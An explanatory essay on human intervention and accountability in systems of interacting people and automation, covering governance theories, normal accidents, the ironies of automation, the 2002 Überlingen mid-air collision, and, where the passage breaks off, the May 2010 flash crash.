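# Human intervention in systems of interacting people and machines: what limits it, and who answers for the outcome

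## What a hybrid system is and what it takes to intervene in one

A hybrid socio-technical system is a system whose behaviour results from people, automated components and organisations acting on one another. Examples include electricity grids, stock markets, air traffic, cloud computing services and fleets of driverless taxis. A component is any person, program, device or organisation that acts or decides within the system. Sociologists, engineers and psychologists have studied such systems for decades, often after an accident. They keep asking how far people can still change the course of a system while it runs, and who is accountable for the outcome. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it.

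Many hybrid systems contain no artificial intelligence (AI). A relay that disconnects an overloaded power line follows a fixed rule, but it acts without human approval, and the people in the control room have to take its actions into account. Much of what we know about intervening in hybrid systems comes from these older systems, because investigators have documented their failures closely.

A car with a brake assistant, a device that brakes by itself when its sensors detect an obstacle, is an everyday example of a hybrid system. If a child runs into the road and the car stops, a bystander cannot tell whether the driver or the device braked, and often both did. Weyer and Reineke (2005), in *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*, conclude from this example that the decision belongs to the driver, the assistant and the other devices together. The system also extends beyond the car. The driver behind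 sees the brake lights and brakes, or an assistant in that car does, and so on down the column of cars. This is a cascade, a chain in which the failure or reaction of one component triggers the next.

### Central control and self-organisation

Johannes Weyer, a sociologist of technology in Dortmund, describes hybrid systems as made up of "human and non-human decision makers". He distinguishes three grades of action, following the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. At the lowest grade, a thing merely causes changes, as a dishwasher does. At the middle grade, it chooses between alternatives, as an autopilot does. At the highest, it controls its behaviour and gives that behaviour a meaning. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer leave open whether only people reach this grade. Once a device reaches the middle grade, anyone who wants to intervene has to anticipate its choice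 as well as the situation.

Weyer distinguishes two modes of governance that create order among such components. In one, central control, somebody with an overview gives orders and the others obey. Railways and ground-based air traffic control work this way. The controller can look after the safety of the whole system and is responsible for it. But the controller lacks the knowledge of people on the spot, and a mistake in the central design can keep those people from doing what an emergency requires.

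In decentralised self-organisation, each component monitors its surroundings and acts on its own rules, and order emerges from their combined actions. An example is drivers whose navigation devices direct them around a traffic jam. Each driver gains, but nobody checks how the detour affects the side streets. When enough drivers take it, the side streets fill, the main road clears, and the devices direct drivers back to the main road. This is feedback, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. Self-organisation copes well with unforeseen events. When its result is harmful, though, there may be no point from which anyone can correct it, and responsibility is spread among the participants.

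Networked computers permit a third arrangement, central control of decentralised parts, in which a centre collects data from every device and can intervene in each one. Weyer takes this idea from the American researcher Gene Rochlin, who regarded it as a danger because it removes the slack people need to improvise. Weyer calls the resulting dilemma a "double trap", because self-organising systems may get out of control, and the structures that would restrain them may destroy the flexibility that made them useful. His example is the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in 2002. *Modes of Governance of Hybrid Systems* uses the same case and describes aviation as a field already experimenting with mixtures of the two modes.

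In a later version of the theory, *Governance of Complex Systems*, Weyer, Adelt and Hoffmann (2015) treat control and coordination as basic mechanisms that can be combined, rather than as alternatives. The mix differs on three levels: the negotiations in which the parties settle the rules, the regulation of a whole sector, and daily operation. A system can therefore fail because one level works badly or because two levels do not fit together. They also concede that governance research has few usable indicators of which mode performs better, so there is no general answer to which mode leaves more room for intervention. Under central control, one person's intervention can have far-reaching effects, good or bad, while under self-organisation many people can intervene, but each has only a limited effect and possibly none can change the whole system.

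### Why small failures spread

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, came to the subject through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted risky technologies along two dimensions. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system affect one another in ways that no designer expected and no operator can grasp in time. (An operator is a person whose job is to watch or direct the running system; the company that runs it is the operating company.) The second is tight coupling, which means that components depend on one another so directly that a change in one reaches the next with little delay or slack, so the surprises that complexity produces cascade through the system.

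Looking back after almost thirty years, Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and spread through the system. Such accidents are "normal" because the system's design makes them possible, not because they are frequent. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, take the idea to mean that individual misbehaviour or negligence is not the main cause. If this is right, a search for the culprit after such an accident will often find people who did nothing very wrong.

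Better design cannot remove these accidents, because the safeguards added after a failure, such as a second pump, another alarm or an automatic cut-out, also add to the complexity that caused it. Each is a further component with its own ways of failing and its own connections to the rest of the system. Safeguards also change which risks people are willing to take. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose rocket joints had two rubber seals each. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, so the pair never gave independent protection. Yet managers had judged a launch in cold weather acceptable because there was a second seal.

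Perrow proposed building systems in modules, so that a failure stays inside the module where it began. He wanted society to give up any system that could not be built this way and could cause a catastrophe, and he counted existing nuclear power plants among such systems. He saw Chernobyl and Fukushima as failures of management, which complexity and coupling made worse but did not cause. Fukushima's operating company eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

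High-reliability researchers, beginning with a group at Berkeley, replied that some organisations run dangerous and complex technology for years with hardly a serious accident. Rochlin and colleagues studied American aircraft carriers and found constant training, overlapping checks by people who knew one another's jobs, and a rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must suspend flight operations when danger requires it. On this view, the right habits and attitudes can prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

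Leveson and colleagues, writing as engineers, find that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers use "tightly coupled" carelessly. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and most tightly coupled technologies, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate. Many oil refineries and chemical plants, which he put in the low-risk quarter of his chart, have high accident rates. The high-reliability researchers counted air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that people keep safe by skill, but its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to repair a mistake. Aircraft carriers also have slack in peacetime, because crews can delay or divert aircraft.

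The criticism seriously weakens Perrow's ranking of industries but has little effect on his mechanism, which Leveson and colleagues call basically obvious and correct. It does change how coupling should be understood, because coupling is mostly something engineers choose. They often choose tighter coupling because loosely coupled systems are less efficient. How much people can intervene therefore depends on decisions made long before anything goes wrong.

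### What counts as an intervention

Oversight means watching a system, understanding its state and being able to intervene when needed. An intervention is a deliberate human act that changes how a running system behaves, either temporarily or in a single case. The idea that an intervention is temporary comes from *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026), which builds on Herrmann's earlier work with Albrecht Schmidt. In Herrmann's sense of the term, the automation takes over again after an intervention, and everyone concerned can tell that it has.

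An emergency stop differs from an intervention, as Herrmann's example of the brake assistant in lorries shows. When cars join a motorway close in front of a lorry, the assistant may brake hard for no good reason, so some drivers switch it off there, and some then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time and signal its return. A full stop also requires a restart, which may be slow and expensive. People therefore hesitate to use one, and instead let a doubtful process run or improvise a workaround that the rules may not allow.

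A stop also presupposes a safe stopped state, in which the system can be halted without the halt itself causing serious harm. An aircraft in flight, unlike a car in a parking space, has no such state. Under Herrmann's distinction, pausing a process and later letting it resume as before is the simplest kind of intervention rather than a stop.

Unlike an intervention, a reconfiguration lasts. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine. Turning the knob for a stronger cup is an intervention if the setting is back to normal for the next colleague, and a reconfiguration if the change stays. The distinction matters when several people share a system, because each needs to rely on it being in the expected state. If people keep intervening in the same situation, that is a sign that somebody should reconfigure the system.

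Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take, above all by how much planning they require. He applies the levels both to continuous processes, such as driving, and to decisions about single cases, such as warehouse orders.

| Level | What the person does | Example in a continuous process | Example in decisions on cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Interrupts the automation and lets it resume | Pausing automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Delaying one order until a storm is over |
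| 2 | Takes over by hand, or changes one result | Steering past a construction site | Entering the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Reducing speed through a scenic landscape | Removing certain goods from priority handling |
| 4 | Makes such a change as an experiment | Raising the threshold of a heating alarm to see whether the alarm was needed | Avoiding a route to see whether rush-hour deliveries speed up |
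| 5 | Makes a change for a future period or a type of case | Reducing garden watering for some days | Holding back a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Influences several interdependent processes, aware of the side effects | Delaying several power-hungry devices in a home until the sun is back | Suspending an order until a court has ruled, though other deliveries depend on it |

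At the first level, a person has to do little more than decide when to resume. At the second she can rely on routine, and at the third she has to predict what a changed threshold will do. At the fourth level, experiments, she also has to read the result and revise the plan. At the fifth the result comes late, so she has to rely on planning instead of feedback. At the sixth she must also foresee how changing one process will affect the others.

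Herrmann derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and he has not tested it. He says tests would be hard because complete interfaces for intervention do not yet exist and the situations that call for them are rare. His examples of the sixth level are also mild, such as a washing machine that waits for the sun, which harms nobody.

The sixth level connects Herrmann's scheme to Perrow's. Herrmann sorts interventions by what the person does and has in mind. In a tightly coupled system, someone may believe she is pausing a single process, which is a first-level intervention, when her pause also affects five others. Her act then has the reach of the sixth level without the foresight that belongs to it, and interactive complexity often makes that foresight unattainable.

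### Five steps, and what automation does to them

In every intervention, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, act, and wait for the effect.

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for such oversight to reduce risk. The person needs causal power, meaning that her action makes a real difference; a stop button that does not work gives her none. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation and her options. She needs self-control, including the ability to stay attentive, which Sterz and colleagues doubt a normal person could maintain while watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles in which nothing happens. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce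 the risk. The conditions cover the first four steps well. They cover time only implicitly, since an action that comes too late has no causal power over the harm.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to these abilities when a machine does the regular work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covered chemical plants, power stations and cockpits long before modern AI. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as he can. The operator keeps the tasks he could not work out how to automate, which are the rare and difficult ones, and loses the daily practice that would have prepared her for them.

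The damage reaches every step, starting with noticing. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend is visible until the process is beyond control.

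Understanding takes time that an emergency may not allow. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in after passive monitoring lacks that understanding and must act on minimal information. Her general knowledge of the plant also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. The computer considers more factors than she can, and faster, so she cannot check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the computer was given the task because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to say on what grounds she should overrule it.

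The operator must then act and wait for the result. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level steadily and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. After long monitoring, an experienced operator starts to act like an inexperienced one, because the sense of when and how strongly to act is the first to fade. She also has to wait for the plant to respond before each move, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own last correction.

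Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of every shift or, if that isn't possible, train on simulators, though no one can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The last irony she described is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training. She also noted a concern that plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that a later generation would not have those skills.

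*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists tend to treat variation in what people do as a defect to remove or control, even though few of their usual solutions would work without people who adapt. This fits with Bainbridge, because adapting is a skill that needs exercise. The carrier crews that Rochlin and colleagues watched get this exercise all the time. They also have permission to intervene, so a sailor who halts flight operations for no good reason may be criticised but faces no penalty. According to Herrmann, many employees in offices and factories will likewise reject an AI system's output only if the organisation backs them.

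### How late a correction may come

Skill and permission are of no use if the correction arrives too late, and for simple cases control theory gives an exact limit. Let *x* be the size of a disturbance, say the distance of some quantity from its proper value. Left alone, it grows at rate *a*, which means that it doubles every 0.69/*a* seconds. Someone pushes back in proportion to the disturbance, with strength *k*. But the push responds to the disturbance as it was *T* seconds earlier, where *T* is the time that all five steps take together. In symbols:

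d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

The strength *k* has to satisfy two demands. It must be greater than *a*, or the push is weaker than the growth. It must also stay below a ceiling. Too strong a push based on an old reading carries the system past its proper value, the next push carries it too far the other way, and the swings widen. The longer the delay, the lower this ceiling. When *a* times *T* reaches 1, the ceiling has come down to the floor and no strength works. A system of this kind can therefore be stabilised only if

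*a* · *T* < 1

The ceiling is the strength at which the system's swings neither grow nor die out. For a swing of frequency *ω*, the equation requires *a* = *k* cos(*ωT*) and *ω* = *k* sin(*ωT*). Dividing the second by the first gives tan(*ωT*)/(*ωT*) = 1/(*aT*). For the slowest such swing, *ωT* lies between zero and a quarter turn, where the left side is greater than 1, so a solution exists there only when *aT* is less than 1.

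If a disturbance doubles every 2 seconds, *a* is 0.69/2, or 0.35 per second, and the correction must arrive within 1/0.35, or about 2.9 seconds. As a rule of thumb, the whole intervention has to fit into less than one and a half doublings. A person who needs 10 seconds for all five steps can control a disturbance only if *a* is below 0.1 per second, which means that it doubles more slowly than about every 7 seconds. An operator who first needs 15 minutes to form Bainbridge's picture of the plant could control only disturbances that double more slowly than about every ten minutes.

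Intervening is also hard when the delay is just inside the limit, because only a narrow range of strengths works. For the disturbance that doubles every 2 seconds, any strength between 0.35 and about 1.36 works if the delay is 1 second, but if the delay is 2.5 seconds, the strength must be between 0.35 and 0.43. A person would have to judge the strength almost exactly, and people lose their feel for strength and timing without practice.

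This simple model has one quantity, a constant rate of growth and a single corrector who reacts only to the size of the disturbance. In real systems, growth may speed up or stop at some physical limit, and several people and programs may try to correct the same disturbance without information about each other. The model's limit on delay can also be too strict, because somebody who sees where a trend is heading and acts on the forecast can work with a longer delay. Experienced operators do roughly this when they move a process without waiting for its response. The model describes operators who have to wait and see, as people do after years of monitoring.

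Bainbridge drew a similar boundary without the formula. If a process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, she can shut it down by hand. If it fails somewhat faster, responses she has practised until they need no thought may give her more time. If it fails within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. Where nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

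Designers can also leave the person's speed unchanged and give the disturbance less chance to grow, or further to travel before it does harm. Rochlin and colleagues mention a rule of civil air traffic control that keeps aircraft a fixed distance of five miles apart, so that a controller's mistake takes longer to become a collision.

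## The mid-air collision over Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided above Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died: 60 passengers and nine crew members in the Tupolev, and the two pilots of the Boeing. In the last minute before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich and an automatic device on each aircraft were both working to separate them. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal bureau for aircraft accidents, either one alone would have prevented the collision.

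### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup for when a controller fails to keep two aircraft apart. It uses no AI, follows fixed rules and needs no equipment on the ground.

Large aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to incoming signals. TCAS sends such signals to nearby aircraft. It calculates another aircraft's distance from the time a reply takes, finds its bearing with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. Every second, it uses a series of replies to recalculate when the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart in altitude they will be then.

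If two aircraft are going to pass too close, each crew gets two messages. At high altitude, the first is a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the closest point. A synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. The second, at about 35 seconds, is a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The devices on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet, the Boeing some 50 feet lower. The devices follow rules that avoid making flight paths cross, so the Boeing was to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

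A pilot has to carry out a TCAS resolution advisory by switching off the autopilot and, within five seconds, beginning to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The advisories over Überlingen came 36 seconds before the collision. After five seconds to react, each aircraft could have climbed or descended a little over 700 feet, so they would have passed about 1,400 feet apart. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European organisation for air navigation, simulated the encounter and confirmed that the advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them.

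If one crew does nothing, the other's manoeuvre still creates several hundred feet of separation. But a crew that manoeuvres against its advisory cancels out the other crew's manoeuvre.

### The last minute

The collision happened over Germany, in airspace that Zurich controlled on Germany's behalf. The Zurich controller had cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet, and it arrived there at 21:29:50 (universal time, two hours behind local time). Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew called him for the first time and reported the same altitude. The aircraft were still 64 nautical miles apart, on courses that crossed at a right angle, and he did not notice the conflict. To keep them the prescribed 1,000 feet apart vertically with a normal descent, he needed to tell the Tupolev's crew no later than 21:33:49 to descend, 103 seconds before the collision, but he gave the instruction one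 minute after that deadline.

| Seconds left | In the Tupolev | In the Boeing | In the Zurich control room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic"; the co-pilot is away from his seat | |
| 43 | | | The controller begins to instruct the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" | The controller finishes speaking |
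| 34 | | The pilot has switched off the autopilot and begins to descend | |
| 33 | The co-pilot points out the instruction to climb | | |
| 32 | | | A loudspeaker announces a conflict; nobody hears it |
| 29 | The crew acknowledges the controller's instruction | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 19 | The instructor looks for the Boeing on the wrong side | | The controller reports traffic on the right; it is on the left |
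| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | The controller is dealing with a third aircraft and misses the report |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | | The radar image shows the Boeing's descent for the first time |
| 2 | | The pilot pushes the control column fully forward | |
| 1 | The pilot pulls the control column back abruptly | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet, at 21:35:32 | Collision | |

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on the TCAS display about a minute and a half before the controller told them to descend. They already expected to have to avoid it, so the instruction fitted their expectation. The instructor, who was the airline's chief pilot and in command of the flight, ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. When the TCAS voice called "climb, climb", the crew would have had to reverse a manoeuvre they had just begun in order to follow it.

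The co-pilot who objected had no official function on this flight and was sitting behind the others. He said that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down." The co-pilot asked, "descend?" The controller then repeated his instruction, because nobody had acknowledged the first one, and this ended the discussion. Eight seconds before the collision, the co-pilot tried again. The BFU concluded that he alone had judged the advisory correctly. He could only make a remark, whereas on the aircraft carriers described earlier, even the lowest-ranking sailor must suspend flight operations when he sees danger.

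The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction to descend. Both aircraft were then descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height. The Boeing's TCAS detected that the conflict persisted and called for a steeper descent. When the pilot complied, the height difference shrank further.

The version of TCAS on board both aircraft could reverse its advisories if a crew manoeuvred the wrong way. But the designers feared that frequent reversals would make pilots distrust the device, so they allowed one only if, among other conditions, the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft never met that condition because they were descending together at about the same altitude.

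The controller knew none of this. The TCAS equipment could transmit advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated that function, so he depended on the pilots to report them by radio. The Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after the advisory, because the pilot was at first alone at the controls and the frequency was then busy with the conversation between the controller and the Tupolev. The report overlapped with a call from another aircraft on another frequency. The radar was not much help either, because its image updated only every 12 seconds, and in that time the two aircraft came more than four kilometres closer to each other. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend and considered the problem solved. The BFU doubts that he could have worked out a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending.

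### Why the controller noticed so late

That night Zurich was redrawing the sectors of its upper airspace, and technicians had to disconnect several systems for the work. At 21:13 they began switching the radar workstations to a reduced mode, in which the screen no longer displayed the conflict alert that marks aircraft about to come too close. The controller knew that this mode required seven nautical miles between aircraft instead of five, but not that it removed the alert. On a normal night the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, when one routine instruction would have been enough to prevent it. A spoken alert still worked, but it came only 32 seconds before the collision, sounded once and did not require anyone to confirm it.

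The technicians also wanted to switch off the main telephone system. The controller refused at first because he needed it, then agreed when the departing system manager asked again and said it would be back in about 15 minutes. The backup system turned out to have a fault. When a delayed Airbus approached the small airport of Friedrichshafen, the controller tried seven times to phone the tower there. The calls occupied him while the two aircraft at 36,000 feet drew closer.

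Controllers at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe received their own conflict alert 128 seconds before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They did not consider warning the pilots directly on the emergency frequency, because the rules required them to consult the responsible controller first, and they could not reach him. The main telephone system was working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody had told the Zurich controller. Three calls from Karlsruhe went unanswered.

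The Airbus also required a second radar screen and a second radio frequency at the neighbouring desk, so the controller rolled his chair between the two desks. The screens had different scales, and pilots on one frequency could not hear those on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same moment. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, in a lounge beyond calling distance. Neither of them knew then that the Airbus was coming. Controllers in Zurich had taken such breaks on quiet nights for years, and the management knew and tolerated it. The custom began when three controllers worked the night shift, and it continued after the number was reduced to two.

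Other people in the room might have helped. Management had assigned a coordinator to liaise between technicians and controllers, and an additional system manager was on duty, but nobody had explained their tasks to the controller, who took them for technicians. The controller's assistants saw no reason to ask whether he needed help. They told investigators that they did not comment on controllers' work because some controllers considered such comments overstepping. The company's risk manager could not assess the plan for the night because he did not know about it.

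Most of these conditions were harmless by themselves. The BFU did not consider the reduced radar mode unsafe in itself, provided that people understood which functions it removed. The accident resembles Perrow's normal accident, in which small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. It only partly fits his strict definition, because management had accepted a night shift in which nobody was present to notice the controller's mistakes. In May 2001 the same controller, working alone, had let two aircraft come too close, and the lack of a second controller had made that incident worse.

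### Which instruction came first

The rules were unclear about whether the Tupolev's crew should obey TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation rules, described TCAS in its operating procedures as an aid to pilots, who remained free to use "their best judgement". Another ICAO text warned pilots never to manoeuvre against a resolution advisory, but it was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller ranks higher, but it also required pilots to follow the advisory if the two conflicted.

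The Tupolev's flight manual contained the same contradiction. It described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and it listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. But it also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory, so the crew violated the manual when they followed the controller's instruction.

Training might have settled the matter, but it differed greatly between the crews. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, the captain only a week earlier. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course with 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practice in a parked aircraft. Their airline had no simulator with TCAS and said the pilots had never experienced an advisory in flight. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic routes.

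There were reasons for putting the controller first. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, whereas a controller normally has an overview of the traffic and can resolve a conflict minutes in advance. Weyer and Reineke cite a Russian author who defended his country's practice on these grounds. But a controller who has not resolved the conflict in those minutes has lost this advantage, and seconds before a collision his information is older than the information in the cockpit. The crews could not have relied on sight either, because on a dark night at that height they could not have judged the other aircraft's altitude or path from its lights. The BFU therefore considered only one procedure acceptable, which is to follow the advisory immediately and then report it.

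### Did two modes of control collide?

Weyer and Reineke read the accident as a clash between the two modes of governance introduced earlier. The controller represents central control, because he is supposed to have an overview and gives orders. TCAS represents self-organisation, because two devices coordinate the manoeuvres without him. Weyer and Reineke consider the two modes incompatible, since one concentrates responsibility in the controller and the other distributes it: "But you cannot do both at once." The pilot has to resolve the contradiction. Because of automation, he no longer has to decide whether to climb or descend, but he has to make the harder decision of whether to trust the device.

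The investigators' evidence supports the core of this reading. The controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, and the advisories would have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The instruction and the advisories failed in combination. The simple model of delay in the previous section had one corrector, but here there were two, and neither adjusted to what the other was doing.

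Weyer and Reineke's chronology is less reliable. It puts both advisories before the controller's instruction, while in the BFU's reconstruction only the traffic advisory came first. The controller began speaking seven seconds before the resolution advisory and finished just as it sounded, so the crew had already started to carry out his instruction when the advisory arrived. Weyer and Reineke also describe the instructor as unfamiliar with TCAS, whereas the BFU found that he had completed the training but lacked practice.

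Weyer and Reineke go too far in claiming that the two modes cannot operate together. The BFU treats them as consecutive: the controller keeps aircraft apart, and TCAS takes over as a "last line of defence" if he fails. On this view, the problem lay in the handover, and a rule can settle in advance whose instruction pilots follow during the last 35 seconds. The Boeing's crew already followed such a rule. A clash of logics also does not explain why the controller noticed the conflict so late, as Weyer and Reineke acknowledge when they list the organisational failures in Zurich. If he had acted a minute earlier, TCAS would not have issued a resolution advisory.

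Their other criticism is more convincing. They call the lack of a link from TCAS to the ground the "missing link" in aviation safety. Under the ICAO procedures of 2002, a controller was no longer responsible for separating an aircraft once it left its assigned path to follow an advisory. But he learned of this only if a pilot had time to tell him, and until then he kept giving instructions without knowing that his authority had ended.

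### What changed afterwards

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend against an advisory to climb. In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. In this one situation, automated coordination takes precedence over a human instruction. The rule works even if the controller doesn't know about the advisory, because only the crews have to follow it.

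Engineers also changed the conditions under which TCAS reverses its advisories. They had developed the modification before the accident, and Eurocontrol tested it on the data from Überlingen. The test showed that TCAS would have reversed its advisories, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new instruction. The modification became part of TCAS version 7.1, whose standard appeared in 2008. The European Union required this version in new aircraft from March 2012 and in older ones by December 2015. The modification covers cases in which a crew manoeuvres the wrong way despite the ICAO rule. TCAS then reverses its advisories to match that crew's manoeuvre, and the crew that obeyed has to change direction.

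Modern transponders can transmit resolution advisories to ground radar, but only some air navigation organisations display them on controllers' screens. ICAO does not require this display.

The argument for showing advisories on controllers' displays is that radio reports come late and sometimes not at all. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report that it was following its advisory, and a crew that ignores its advisory, as the Tupolev's did, has no such report to make. A controller who sees the advisory can stop giving instructions that contradict it and keep other aircraft out of the way.

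Opponents of showing TCAS advisories on controllers' screens point to delay, because an advisory appears only with the next radar image and may have changed by then. They also worry that it would be unclear who is responsible for separation. At present the controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft when it follows an advisory, and he learns this from the pilot's report. A symbol on the screen shows what TCAS has instructed, which may differ from what the crew is doing, so a controller who relies on it may stop separating an aircraft that is not manoeuvring. He may also be tempted to help when he should keep quiet.

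The timing at Überlingen partly supports both sides. The radar image in Zurich was renewed at 21:35:12 and 21:35:24, so the previous renewal must have come at about 21:35:00, four seconds after the advisories and three seconds before the controller repeated his instruction. A display of the advisories might have kept him from repeating it, if he had read and understood it in those three seconds, but it could not have prevented his first instruction. At 21:35:12 it would have shown him a Tupolev descending against an advisory to climb, and it is far from clear what he should have said then. A display is therefore a useful addition to the rule that crews follow TCAS, but it would not replace that rule well.

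The Swiss authorities and the air navigation company, Skyguide, did not put all the blame on the controller. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In a statement of 19 May 2004, *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident*, the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged errors in Switzerland and announced that the country's president had apologised to the president of Russia. In February of that year, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller.

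In September 2007 the district court of Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. It gave three managers suspended twelve-month prison sentences and the fourth employee a suspended fine. By law the BFU investigates only to prevent further accidents, and it had assigned no blame. But it had listed as one of the causes that management had for years tolerated one controller working the night shift while the other rested.

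## Automated trading: the crash of May 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

The controller in Zurich had authority over both aircraft, though he used it too late. Nobody has that kind of authority over a stock market, which is almost entirely self-organised. Each participant sends orders to buy or sell for its own reasons, and together these orders set the prices. The company that runs an exchange matches the orders and sets the trading rules, but it does not tell anyone what to buy.

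Computer programs send a large share of the orders. Execution programs split a big order, for instance from an investment fund, into pieces and send them to the market over time. Other programs act as market makers, which buy from people who want to sell at once, sell to people who want to buy at once, and earn the small difference between the two prices. Market makers try to hold little stock, because one sharp fall in price can wipe out many small profits. The fastest of these traders, called high-frequency traders, react within thousandths of a second. The programs at the centre of the crash of May 2010 and of Knight Capital's losses in 2012 followed fixed rules and used no AI.

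### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, although no news explained either movement. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) put the Dow Jones index's loss at about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. On 30 September, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures, published joint findings. These appear with the later recommendations in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The findings drew in part on an early version of another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), economists who could see which account made each trade.

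The crash began in a futures contract, the E-mini S&P 500, which trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Its value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and one contract was then worth about $55,000. An investor who owns shares and fears that prices will fall can sell E-minis. If they do fall, the profit on the contracts will offset the loss on the shares.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which Aldrich and colleagues identify as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, for this purpose. It left the sale to an execution program, which aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. Prices had been falling all day amid worries about European debt, and there were fewer orders to buy than usual.

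High-frequency traders and other market makers were among the first buyers, and they soon resold the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has different prices in two places, also bought cheap E-minis while selling the shares in the index, or a fund that holds them. Their trades spread the fall from futures to shares.

The decline became steep at about 2:42. By 2:45:28 the orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied. It had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4% in the next 23.

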